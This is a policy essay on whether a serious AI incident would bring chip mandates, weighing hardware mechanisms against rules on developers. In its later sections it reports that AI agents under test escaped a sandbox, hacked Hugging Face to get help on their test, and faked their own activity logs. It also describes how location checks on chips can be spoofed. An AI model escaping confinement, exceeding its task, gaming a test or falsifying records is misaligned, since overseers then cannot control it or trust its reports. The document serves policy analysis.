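# Whether a major AI misuse or loss-of-control incident would produce AI chip mandates

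## The question and the rules a government could choose from

A chip mandate is a legal requirement that AI chips, the specialised processors on which companies train and run advanced AI models, carry a governance feature before anyone may sell, export or use them. The feature might verify a chip's location, or it might be a lock that requires a current licence. Researchers have proposed such features since at least early 2024, and a bill to require one kind is before the US Congress. A serious attack or accident involving AI might lead governments to make these proposals law, or to adopt rules that don't cover chips.

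Suppose a criminal group uses an AI system to find and exploit flaws in the software of a regional hospital network. Staff lose access to patient records and scheduling for nine days, ambulances drive to other towns, and some patients die. Within a week, legislators promise to regulate AI, which could mean at least four things.

A mandate could apply to the chips themselves. For example, the Chip Security Act, now before Congress, would require location checks on AI chips that leave the United States.

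AI chip mandates could also cover the buildings that house the chips. Singapore passed such a law in October 2026, covering security, resilience and energy use. Lee (2026) reported in *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* that about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres will need licences, and that the regulator can fine a firm up to S$1 million or 10 per cent of its Singapore turnover. A facility-level rule could go further and let officials shut a site down, but this is difficult. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the US could swiftly and lawfully cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its operator. One reason is that data centres can run on backup power, as they did in two recent events after losing their grid connection.

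Rules could target AI models and the companies that develop them. A bill introduced in the US House on 23 July 2026 would require developers to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown (PYMNTS, *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*, 2026). In Britain, members of the House of Lords have asked for similar emergency powers (Kelly, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, 2026). People who favour rules at this level disagree about what should trigger them. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (and, after an amendment, cost over $100 million in computing). *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues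 that the law should instead cover companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research, whatever models they make. OpenAI's o1-mini, released around the time of the veto, beat many leading models at coding but would almost certainly have fallen below SB 1047's threshold.

Legislators could also leave AI alone and strengthen the defenses of whatever was attacked. After the hospital attack, that would mean security standards and tested backups for hospitals. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting in the journal *Science*, describes a similar approach in biology. Under a US policy issued on 5 November 2026, federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers, who have to verify customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences. The policy came amid worry that AI would make dangerous pathogens easier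 to build, but its duties fall on buyers and sellers of DNA. It covers only orders of 50 base pairs or more, so Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects that an attacker could buy many shorter pieces from different firms and join them. It also applies only to federal grantees, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urges Congress to close that gap. Still, the policy turned a voluntary practice into a requirement. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the momentum behind screening to bipartisan security concerns, industry support for binding rules and a run of biosecurity incidents.

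### The incidents and the models

Three kinds of incident come up repeatedly in the debate. In a biological incident, someone uses AI to help make or spread a pathogen or toxin. In a cyber incident, someone uses AI to break into computer systems or disrupt them. In an autonomous-agent incident, an AI system takes harmful actions that its developer or operator did not intend, and if they cannot readily stop it, they have lost control. Biological and cyber incidents usually involve misuse by someone who intends harm. The categories can be hard to tell apart. For example, investigators of the hospital attack might need weeks to work out whether a gang directed the intrusion or an agent went beyond its instructions.

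How people get access to the model also matters. A closed model runs on its developer's or a hosting company's servers, and the host can log what users do and cut them off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters (the "weights") and run them on suitable hardware, and nobody can recall the copies.

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden, visible and harmful event that draws the attention of the public and policymakers to a problem at the same time. A policy window is the short period in which that attention coincides with a ready proposal and the political will to pass it. A proposal that needs three more years of engineering can miss the window.

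### What a chip could do for a regulator

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature in a chip, its server or its firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip) that verifies or limits where or how people use the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes four such mechanisms. Some might not require redesigned chips, because recent AI chips already hold secret keys that they can use to prove their identity.

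Location verification uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge. The chip signs a reply with a private key unique to it, and the server times the round trip. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that takes ten milliseconds came from at most 1,500 kilometres away, and several landmarks together narrow the area. Real internet traffic is slower and takes detours, so a useful system would estimate distance from typical delays. This estimate is tighter but easier to fool, since a smuggler with a private fibre line can make a distant chip look near. A smuggler who manages to copy the key out of the chip can answer the challenge from a permitted country while the chip is elsewhere.

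Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, put the cost at under $1 million for the firmware and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the landmarks, which is very little for the chip industry. The system cannot detect a chip in a crate or a warehouse. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 assessment from a Georgetown University research centre, found that location checks are useful for generating leads on smugglers but have significant shortcomings that had received too little attention. The checks also only report where a chip is. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for building enforcement into the hardware, points out that current schemes rely on an exporter, a regulator or an inspector to act when a chip is in the wrong place.

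For the hospital attack, location data would matter only if the attackers ran their model on diverted chips. If they rented time from an ordinary cloud provider, the chips would all be at their declared locations.

Renewable licences work more like prepaid credit. A regulator or manufacturer issues a signed digital licence for a fixed amount of computation. The chip checks the signature, counts the computation it performs and, when the allowance runs out, slows down or stops until a new licence arrives. Each licence names one chip and carries a rising serial number, so an owner cannot reuse an old licence or use it on another chip. Intel already sells something similar, charging customers to unlock functions on its processors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarises a design from the research organisation RAND in which a chip without a current licence drops to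 1 per cent of its performance.

Requiring chips to have a renewable licence is the most direct way for a chip feature to stop a system that is already running, so it is the most relevant to loss of control. However, if a licence covers a month of work, a runaway system may keep computing for a month after the regulator refuses to renew it. Shorter licences reduce this delay but make every legitimate owner depend on frequent renewals. The regulator would also have to know which chips the system was running on.

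Workload attestation lets a chip produce a signed statement about what it has been doing. The simplest version reports a count of operations, which would let a regulator check a developer's claim about the size of a training run. More ambitious versions would prove that a developer had run a particular safety test, or had left a particular dataset out of training, without revealing the code or the data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes on-chip checks as the most transparent option, because every other method has to infer what a chip is doing from the outside, but it also describes the hardware-security problems as severe and unsolved. An owner can also split a job among several providers so that no single record shows its full size.

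After an incident, attestation records might help investigators establish which model ran where. They would be much less useful for preventing one, because a model does more or less the same computation whether it is finding a software flaw for a hospital's security team or for an extortion gang.

Cluster limits restrict how many chips can exchange data at high speed. Engineers could seal a fixed set of chips into a pod with only a slow connection to the outside, or give each chip an adjustable cap that only a regulator can raise. These limits target the training of very large models, which currently needs thousands of closely linked chips. Developers are getting better at training over slow connections. Ansari notes that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, though such models are far from the frontier. A cluster limit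 would not stop a small group from running a finished model on a few machines.

Some researchers would rather not choose among these functions in advance. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) proposes a processor beside each AI chip that checks every job against a set of rules. Governments could change the rules later without changing the hardware, and tampering would destroy the chip. Of the designs described here, this is the closest to what people seem to mean by chips that enforce AI policy, but nobody has built it at scale.

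### Why regulators look to computing power

Chips attract interest partly because everything else is hard to control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard argument, which rests on four properties of computing power, or "compute". Compute is detectable, because a large training run takes thousands of chips in a building with a very large power supply. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres in the 100-megawatt class existed in 2023. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. A published algorithm cannot be withdrawn, as the US government learned when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Compute is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and measure their speed. Finally, very few firms make it. TSMC manufactures most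 of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML builds, and Nvidia held over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre AI processors when the paper was written.

High-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced in 2023, according to figures that O'Gara and colleagues cite, so a rule aimed at them would not affect phones, cars or laptops.

All of this describes training much better than use. A handful of companies train the leading models, each in a huge, concentrated computation. Running one copy of a trained model takes only a small fraction of that computing power, and the copies can be anywhere. Existing rules have focused on training, which is easy to see. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10^26.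 Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that these rules impose no obligations on running a model, even though developers now get much of a system's ability at that stage by letting it reason for longer or giving it tools and memory.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that extra computing at run time could make a model trained below a legal threshold as capable as one above it, which undermines thresholds based on training compute. It cites a demonstration in which OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times the compute of the company's smallest reasoning model. But anyone who needs that much computing to get dangerous performance also needs a lot of chips, which makes them easier for a regulator to detect. Compression makes detection harder because it lets consumer hardware run models as capable as the best earlier ones.

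Sastry and colleagues accept that compute rules will do less about small deployments, especially once a model's weights are public. They argue that governments should therefore regulate development, before there are copies that nobody can fully track down. This is reasonable, but it leaves a gap after a disaster. The hospital attackers only ran a model. A rule on training could have helped if it had changed or blocked that model beforehand, but a rule passed after the attack would affect only later models, and the attackers would still have theirs.

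### Two mandates that share a name

Most of the confusion about whether an incident would produce a chip mandate comes from using the term for two quite different laws.

An export mandate covers chips sold abroad and is meant to keep them from countries or buyers that US law bars from having them. The Chip Security Act is an export mandate. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee text, which applies to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The text does not require a feature in the chip, since the Commerce Department could choose periodic on-site audits instead. It also does not cover a chip that goes from the factory to a data centre in Virginia and stays there.

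A general mandate would cover all advanced AI chips, including domestic ones. Its purpose would be to govern what people do with AI, including how large a model they train, whether they ran the required tests, and whether a system keeps running after an order to stop. It would need licences, attestation or cluster limits, because a chip's location alone doesn't show any of these things. No such bill is close to passing in the United States.

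An export mandate and a general mandate address different failures. If the hospital attackers had used a closed model on servers in Virginia, an export mandate would have been irrelevant, though Congress might still pass one because the text was already written and mentioned AI and security. If they had run an open-weight model on smuggled chips, an export mandate would have been somewhat relevant, but a general mandate might still have missed the case if the chips were too old to have the feature.

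An export mandate could lead to a general one. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), an early and influential proposal from a Washington think tank, treats export enforcement as the near-term use of on-chip mechanisms and rules on large-scale training and deployment as a later one. It recommends building the mechanisms into every export-controlled type of data-centre chip and notes that governments need not switch them on immediately. Supporters see this as sensible preparation for an emergency, though a chip owner might reasonably see it as a general mandate introduced in stages. How far an export mandate would go towards a general one depends on which feature it requires. A secure module that can block an unlicensed chip could serve either purpose. Firmware that answers location pings gives a government no control over what the chip computes, so a later general mandate would have to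 start almost from the beginning.

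## The case that an incident would lead to hardware requirements

One reason to expect a general mandate, the kind that governs what chips compute, is that officials may no longer trust developers' assurances. Suppose the hospital attackers had used a closed model whose developer had promised that its safeguards would stop them. Officials would want more than a second promise. The developer could show them test results and a new safety plan, but the government would have few ways to check what the company was training or running in its own data centres. The *flex HEGs memo*, the 2024 proposal for a rule-checking processor beside each AI chip, argues that governments' ability to impose safety rules depends on being sure that no serious attempt to flout them would succeed.

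A legal ban on a model may not provide that assurance, because software is easy to copy and move across borders. *How to not build AGI* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, compares large amounts of computing power to enriched uranium because both are scarce, expensive and hard to make. Unlike uranium, chips can have locks built into them. Apple can already disable a stolen device remotely, and Aguirre thinks similar security hardware could enforce renewable licences on AI chips. A government that doesn't trust the developer and can't recall the software would therefore turn to regulating the hardware.

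The argument is stronger for a loss-of-control incident, because the alternatives to hardware controls are so bad. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers a dangerous system that can obtain computing power, copy itself to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut it down. It cites a RAND report on what governments might try against such a system, including high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the global internet. Even these might fail, partly because some data centres have shielding. Making chips stop when their licences lapse would be mild by comparison, but the mechanism would have to be in the chips before the system escaped.

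*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that adoption limits hardware governance of AI more than technical feasibility does. If that is right, a disaster might give governments and chipmakers a reason to adopt designs they had ignored. But Ansari points out that the mechanisms with the strongest enforcement also attract the strongest objections, over privacy, sovereignty and the power they give to whoever controls them, and that better engineering won't remove these objections. Fear might lead voters to care less about privacy for a while, but it would do less to reassure countries that have few chips of their own and worry about American dominance.

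### Barnett's restraint regime

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the regime governments would need if they decided that further AI development was too dangerous. It comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. States would prohibit training runs above a set amount of computation and move every cluster of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres, where hardware mechanisms would check for tampering and prohibited runs. Officials would track chip production so that new chips went only to those sites. States would also restrict research that undermined the computation limit, such as work on training across many distant machines, and verify one another's compliance.

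Chip features matter most if a government bans large training runs but lets people go on using existing models. If it wanted to stop all computing, which Barnett treats as a last resort, inspectors could confirm that the machines were off. Letting hospitals and banks run their models while banning large training runs requires some way to tell the two kinds of work apart without exposing everyone's data. A government might therefore choose chip monitoring as the less costly way to enforce a ban, even if it does not favor intrusive rules.

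The title refers to the worry that governments will want this regime only after it has stopped being workable. Chips are spreading to more places through smuggling and ordinary sales, and researchers keep publishing better ways to train on scattered hardware. Barnett also cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 in about two years at the low rate, or in about seven months at the high rate. Regulators would have to keep lowering any threshold, and each reduction would bring smaller clusters under monitoring.

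Trained models are even harder to take back. Training leaves copies of a model's weights on many machines, the weights of the leading open models take up only about a terabyte, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy has been deleted. Once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, the regime has to cover running models as well as training them. This is much harder because training may take 10,000 GPUs or more, while running a copy takes only a few.

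Barnett wants governments to act early because nobody can say in advance where the point of no return lies. Under Barnett's plan, governments would find out where existing AI chips are, enforce export controls more strictly, and steer small buyers towards cloud access so that the hardware stays in large, trackable sites. They would keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept verification. New chips would carry always-on location mechanisms and would work only if their location was verified. Governments would also fund or mandate research on distinguishing training from other uses, and require developers to report capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles. They could station inspectors at AI companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants. The United States and China could begin by telling each other where their major data centres are.

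Barnett says these steps would impose relatively small costs today. That seems right for the record-keeping and the diplomacy, but it is less obvious for the location mechanism. If the rule covered domestic sales, requiring chips to prove their location before they run would already amount to a general mandate, and every data centre that bought one would depend on the mechanism. A government that followed all of this advice would have its chip mandate before any incident, while one that ignored it would have to start afterwards, with none of the installed chips built for the purpose.

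### Proposals on the shelf

If a policy window opened, legislators would already have many chip proposals to draw on. CNAS has proposed operating licences that a manufacturer or regulator could decline to renew if, for example, a chip's owner refused a legally required inspection. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a 2025 proposal for continuous licensing of the chips behind a defined class of frontier models, with tamper-resistant modules and geofencing. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) addresses the diplomatic problem that no country wants chips a rival can secretly control. It proposes making the whole design open source, so that any government can audit it, and robust enough to withstand tampering by a state.

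Other proposals would limit how much computation AI developers can use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would temporarily halt training runs above a set amount of computation. Chips would have built-in ceilings on computation and need licences to operate, and a global registry would track them from factory to user. To account for improving algorithms, an expert panel could lower the ceiling whenever a model matched the previous best on a broad set of tests using less computation.

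Aguirre's version would cap the total computation behind any AI output at 10^27 operations, including training, and the speed of any system at 10^20 operations per second. Companies would have to report at one hundredth of those levels, which for speed is roughly a thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips. Aguirre expects both caps to need tightening as hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve.

In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes a global "soft pause" on industrial-scale AI hardware, in which chips would need weekly signatures from several international bodies. The pause is intended to cut the world's computing capacity by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two to buy time in an emergency, according to a passage quoted by Bitcoinist, a cryptocurrency news site. Of all these ideas, this one is the most directly designed for the aftermath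 of an incident, but the signature requirement would have to be built into the chips beforehand.

The most detailed recent plan is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and verify each other's compliance. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its writers, defended its practicality in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published. He said that about 99 per cent of AI-relevant computing power sits in large data centres that governments could declare, and that the first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion. After that, he said, the hardware would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of a new data centre.

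Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, answers that verification hardware doesn't remove the need for trust, because each side would still have to trust the other's initial declarations, the inspectors and the people who settle disputes. Friedman adds that, by the project's own assessment, many of the essential systems do not exist yet. The objection about trust is a fair one to the treaty, but it applies less to a domestic mandate, where one government writes the rules and can send in its own inspectors.

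In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures, so that the two countries can use them later if both want to.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) make the general case for this sort of preparation. They would avoid heavy regulation now and spend almost without limit on the government's ability to regulate later. Recruiting experts, setting up secure ways to share information and writing flexible legal powers all take years, so a government that waits for unmistakable danger will probably regulate badly. Winter and Bullock also warn against writing numbers into statutes, citing SB 1047, the vetoed California bill. Its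 $100 million cost threshold would have been more or less obsolete within months, when the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent under $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind R1.

Winter and Bullock recommend reporting duties, whistleblower protection, model testing, and measures on AI company security and hiring, but not a chip mandate. People who favour chip mechanisms could still use their argument to say that governments should install the features now and leave them switched off. But Winter and Bullock deliberately left out broader emergency powers because a government could use them to punish its opponents, and they see the US Department of War's dispute with Anthropic as an example of such abuse. A dormant switch in every AI chip would raise the same worry. Their reasoning supports tracking chips and funding research on monitoring much more clearly than it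 supports putting locks on them.

### Predictions and recommendations

Nearly all of these writers say what governments should or could do, without predicting what they will do. Barnett writes that governments "may eventually conclude" that AI needs major restrictions, but does not predict that an incident would lead them to that view. O'Gara and colleagues say only that governments may choose to license chips if the risks warrant it. Al Ramiah and colleagues say they do not assume the political will exists. The AI Futures Project calls its plan a recommendation and puts the chance of anything like it happening at 5 to 20 per cent.

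Aguirre comes a little closer to a prediction, saying in a footnote that the will to stop building AGI would most likely spread through either an intense effort at public education or "a pretty significant AI-caused disaster". But Aguirre recommends chip rules without predicting that a disaster would lead to them. Winter and Bullock think that regulation could become politically inevitable if dire risks appeared, but they don't say it would apply to chips. They also discuss Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who firmly predicts a different outcome, that the US government will take advanced AI away from private companies and run it as a national project.

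The one clear forecast that connects incidents to chips is *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, an essay from the blog Forecasting AI Futures. It calls coordination among allied countries on hardware mechanisms "quite likely as an emergency response" to widespread misuse or self-replicating AI. A global treaty would take too long to negotiate, whereas the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands between them control the design of advanced chips, their manufacture and the machines that make them. The essay gives these probabilities:

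| Outcome | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The US requires location verification for exported chips | Before 2028 | About 50% |
| Allied countries coordinate on developing or deploying tamper-resistant chip mechanisms | By 2030 | About 35% |
| The EU requires some form of hardware mechanism | Before 2029 | About 25% |
| The US and China sign an AI treaty that involves such mechanisms | By 2030 | About 15% |

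None of these forecasts is conditional on an incident, so they don't show how much difference one would make. The highest, for an export mandate, combines four routes: about 10 per cent for the Chip Security Act, 5 per cent for a similar law, 20 per cent for a clause in the annual defence bill and 20 per cent for an executive order. Treating the routes as independent gives about 45 per cent, which the author then raised because it felt low. The essay singles out a Chinese attack on Taiwan as likely to raise this number. An agreement to develop mechanisms together, well short of a legal requirement, would satisfy the 35 per cent forecast, the one tied to emergencies. The author admits to having no clear trends or base rates to work from, so the numbers are best read as one careful person's guesses.

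### The most thorough tool and the nearest one

The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that a shocked government would choose the most thorough tool, when it could just as easily choose the most readily available one. After the hospital attack, officials could press the developer to close the attackers' accounts the same day, and legislators could pass a testing requirement or a power to shut down data centres, as some British peers want. None of these measures requires a new chip. Barnett concedes that the monitoring regime is less useful to governments that will accept considerably lower assurance, such as those that rely on legal liability or on companies reporting their own safety results. Most governments now accept that level of assurance for AI.

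Advocates of hardware limits often put other measures first. Aguirre wants strict liability for the most dangerous systems because lawmakers could clarify it quickly, and notes that the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to taking effect. Buterin would turn to the soft pause only if liability rules proved too weak. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. As an early measure, Kokotajlo suggests requiring companies to use 80 per cent of their computing for customers and only 20 per cent for research.

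Governments might require hardware controls after other measures had failed publicly. One incident might lead to testing rules, a second to shutdown powers, and a third or a much worse one to hardware requirements. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* takes a similar view of Europe, where it expects more frequent and more serious incidents to push heavily towards chip requirements. This is plausible, but Barnett's warning suggests that the requirements might come too late. Trying the other measures first would take years, during which chips would spread and dangerous models would need less computing to train. By the time a government required hardware controls, the models it feared might already exist and be able to run on machines outside any monitored site.

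The kind of failure would matter as well as the number. If attackers got past a model's safeguards, the obvious remedy would be better safeguards. But if a developer told regulators it had shut down a dangerous system, and investigators later found it still running in one of the company's data centres, the government would have a much better reason to want chips that could confirm what they were doing. Testing duties, incident reports and shutdown orders all depend to some degree on the developer's honesty.

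## The case that an incident would lead to rules on models and developers

After an accident or a crime, people ask who was responsible, and for most serious AI incidents the easiest answer would be the company that developed the model. Reporters could probably name both within days, but almost nobody would know which chips the model ran on. Prosecutors can sue a developer, and legislators can question its chief executive. On this view, the rule that follows an incident will put duties on whoever people blame, such as testing models, reporting failures or keeping a working off switch.

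An incident like this has already happened. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-weight models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI had been testing how good two of its models, one of them unreleased, were at cyberattacks. It had switched off the filters that normally block such work and confined the agents to an isolated computing environment without internet access. The agents exploited an unknown software flaw to get online, then hacked Hugging Face in search of information that would help them on the test.

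California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. The suit relies on California's general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, so Bonta didn't need an AI statute to bring it. If the court accepts the allegations, an injunction could impose safety duties on OpenAI before any legislature acts.

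Politicians also directed their demands at developers. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that three state lawmakers from California, New York and Illinois called on the leading companies to agree a safety pact. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom's office published recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout a model's life, and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. It could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors. All of these measures apply to developers or their models. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing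 as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

This is weaker evidence about Congress than it looks, because a state doesn't control chip exports and a chip rule for California alone would make little sense, so state officials were always likely to choose developers. Still, the House bill that would let federal officials order AI shutdowns, which appeared two days after OpenAI's announcement, is also a rule on models. Even Ro Khanna, a California congressman who doesn't regret opposing the state's vetoed SB 1047, wants a federal institute to regulate the kind of training he blames for the hack.

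### Where the incident report would go

Another reason to expect rules on developers is that governments already have agencies that deal with AI developers. The EU, California and New York have each passed a law requiring them to report serious incidents.

| | EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | The European Commission's AI Office | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
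| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

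The European duty is the broadest. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must track and document serious incidents and report them along with possible corrective measures. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law. The Act's voluntary code of practice sets the reporting deadlines in days. Since August the Commission has also been able to demand information from a provider, evaluate its model, and order it to restrict or withdraw the model from the market.

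California's law has a narrower trigger. Arnold and Llerena note that SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a "critical safety incident" identically, with four categories. Three require actual harm: an injury or death after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, an injury or death after a loss of control, or harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come to pass. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert its controls, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

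Under these definitions, the hospital attack might not be reportable in California. It would fit none of the categories if a gang directed the intrusion, fewer than 50 people died or were seriously injured, and the damage stayed below $1 billion. If an agent went beyond its instructions, the deaths could make the attack a reportable loss of control. The duty to report would therefore depend on whether the gang or the agent was responsible, which investigators might need weeks to determine. In Europe, the deaths alone would probably make the attack reportable in either case.

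California's SB 53 did not apply to the Hugging Face attack. A state emergency official told a legislative hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported in September. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. Arnold and Llerena think the law's deception category might arguably have covered the attack, but they doubt that an incident with little financial damage and no injuries demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. They also object that the law requires both deception and a higher risk before a company has to file a report, because officials need the report to find out whether an incident involved either.

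Even a report that arrived would contain little. New York requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. In California, the public cannot get the reports through records requests. According to CalMatters (2025), the state will share them with legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets removed, and will publish its first summary of incidents in 2027.

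So far, such a failure has mostly led people to ask for a stronger version of the same rule rather than a different kind of rule. Arnold and Llerena want wider triggers, coverage of unreleased models, and rulemaking and investigative powers for the agencies. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53 after its first year, concludes that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. OpenAI, whose leaders opposed SB 1047, asked the state to toughen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It is much easier to amend a law that already has a sponsor, an agency and some industry support than to write a chip mandate from scratch.

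### Regulating the company

If legislators tighten the rules on developers, they will have to decide which developers the rules cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to cover companies rather than models or uses. Their sample wording defines a "covered frontier developer" as anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They count only five to ten firms at the frontier in the United States.

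Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is more like banking than medicine, because a developer keeps changing its models, combining them and altering the systems around them. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it changes little after it reaches pharmacies, but they supervise a whole bank because a failure in one part of it can make its products elsewhere dangerous overnight. New York has put its new AI office inside its financial regulator, which fits the analogy.

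They also think a computing threshold for models would be hard to administer. Officials would have to decide whether to count the computation used to generate synthetic training data or for failed training runs, and two states might decide differently. Legislators could not easily use a dangerous property, such as a tendency to deceive, as the trigger instead, because developers would then have a reason not to look for it.

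The Hugging Face attack fits this argument well. Bonta attributes it to a company's conduct, saying that the company removed safeguards, built a weak sandbox and missed the warning signs. One of the models was unreleased, so a duty that begins at release would have come too late. Hundreds of agents worked together, and a rule that assesses models one at a time could easily miss the danger of the group. Ball and Ramakrishnan had asked a year earlier whether dozens of small models running in parallel were really safer than one large model.

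A chip mandate would have done little better. Nobody has suggested that the chips were smuggled or in the wrong country, so a location check would have found no violation. A count of operations would have shown a developer running its own models, which is routine. A renewable licence could in principle have stopped the agents, but only after someone noticed that they had escaped.

An entity-based law would also let legislators respond in proportion to the incident. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't endorse particular duties, but they describe a range from disclosure, through independent safety auditors and a chief risk officer who reports to the board, to the constant inspection that nuclear plants receive. Legislators could require more disclosure after a minor incident and inspections after a catastrophe, without placing new burdens on small companies in either case.

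The state laws have moved part of the way. New York's amendments replaced a computing-based definition of a large developer with annual revenue above $500 million, the same threshold California uses, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A revenue test would miss a well-funded laboratory that spends billions on research before it sells anything. A spending test would cover that laboratory, though a company might try to stay under the limit by splitting its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan seem right that courts and regulators already deal with this tactic in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and that it would be conspicuous in an industry with so few large firms.

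### The off switch and the logs

People who favour developer-level rules also claim some practical advantages. The host of a closed model can cut off a user or shut down the whole model in minutes, and its logs could show whether a gang directed the hospital attack or the agent exceeded its instructions. Governments can also act without waiting for new hardware. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) reported that Newsom ordered state agencies on 18 September to develop AI safety rules. He had recommendations two months later.

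The Hugging Face attack gives reason to doubt that a developer would shut down a misbehaving model quickly. Bonta alleges that the attack went on for about two and a half days and that OpenAI, by its own account, learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch days later. Bonta also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A company can stop a model within minutes of deciding to, but it has to notice the problem first. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes congressional testimony by the evaluation group METR that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they are testing.

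The logs were also of limited use. Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI gave outside investigators access to only 18 days of activity, although it had detected irregularities as early as May, and the investigators agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. Bonta's office says its subpoenas produced little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Logs help a government only if it has the legal power to obtain them and they are protected from tampering by the system they record.

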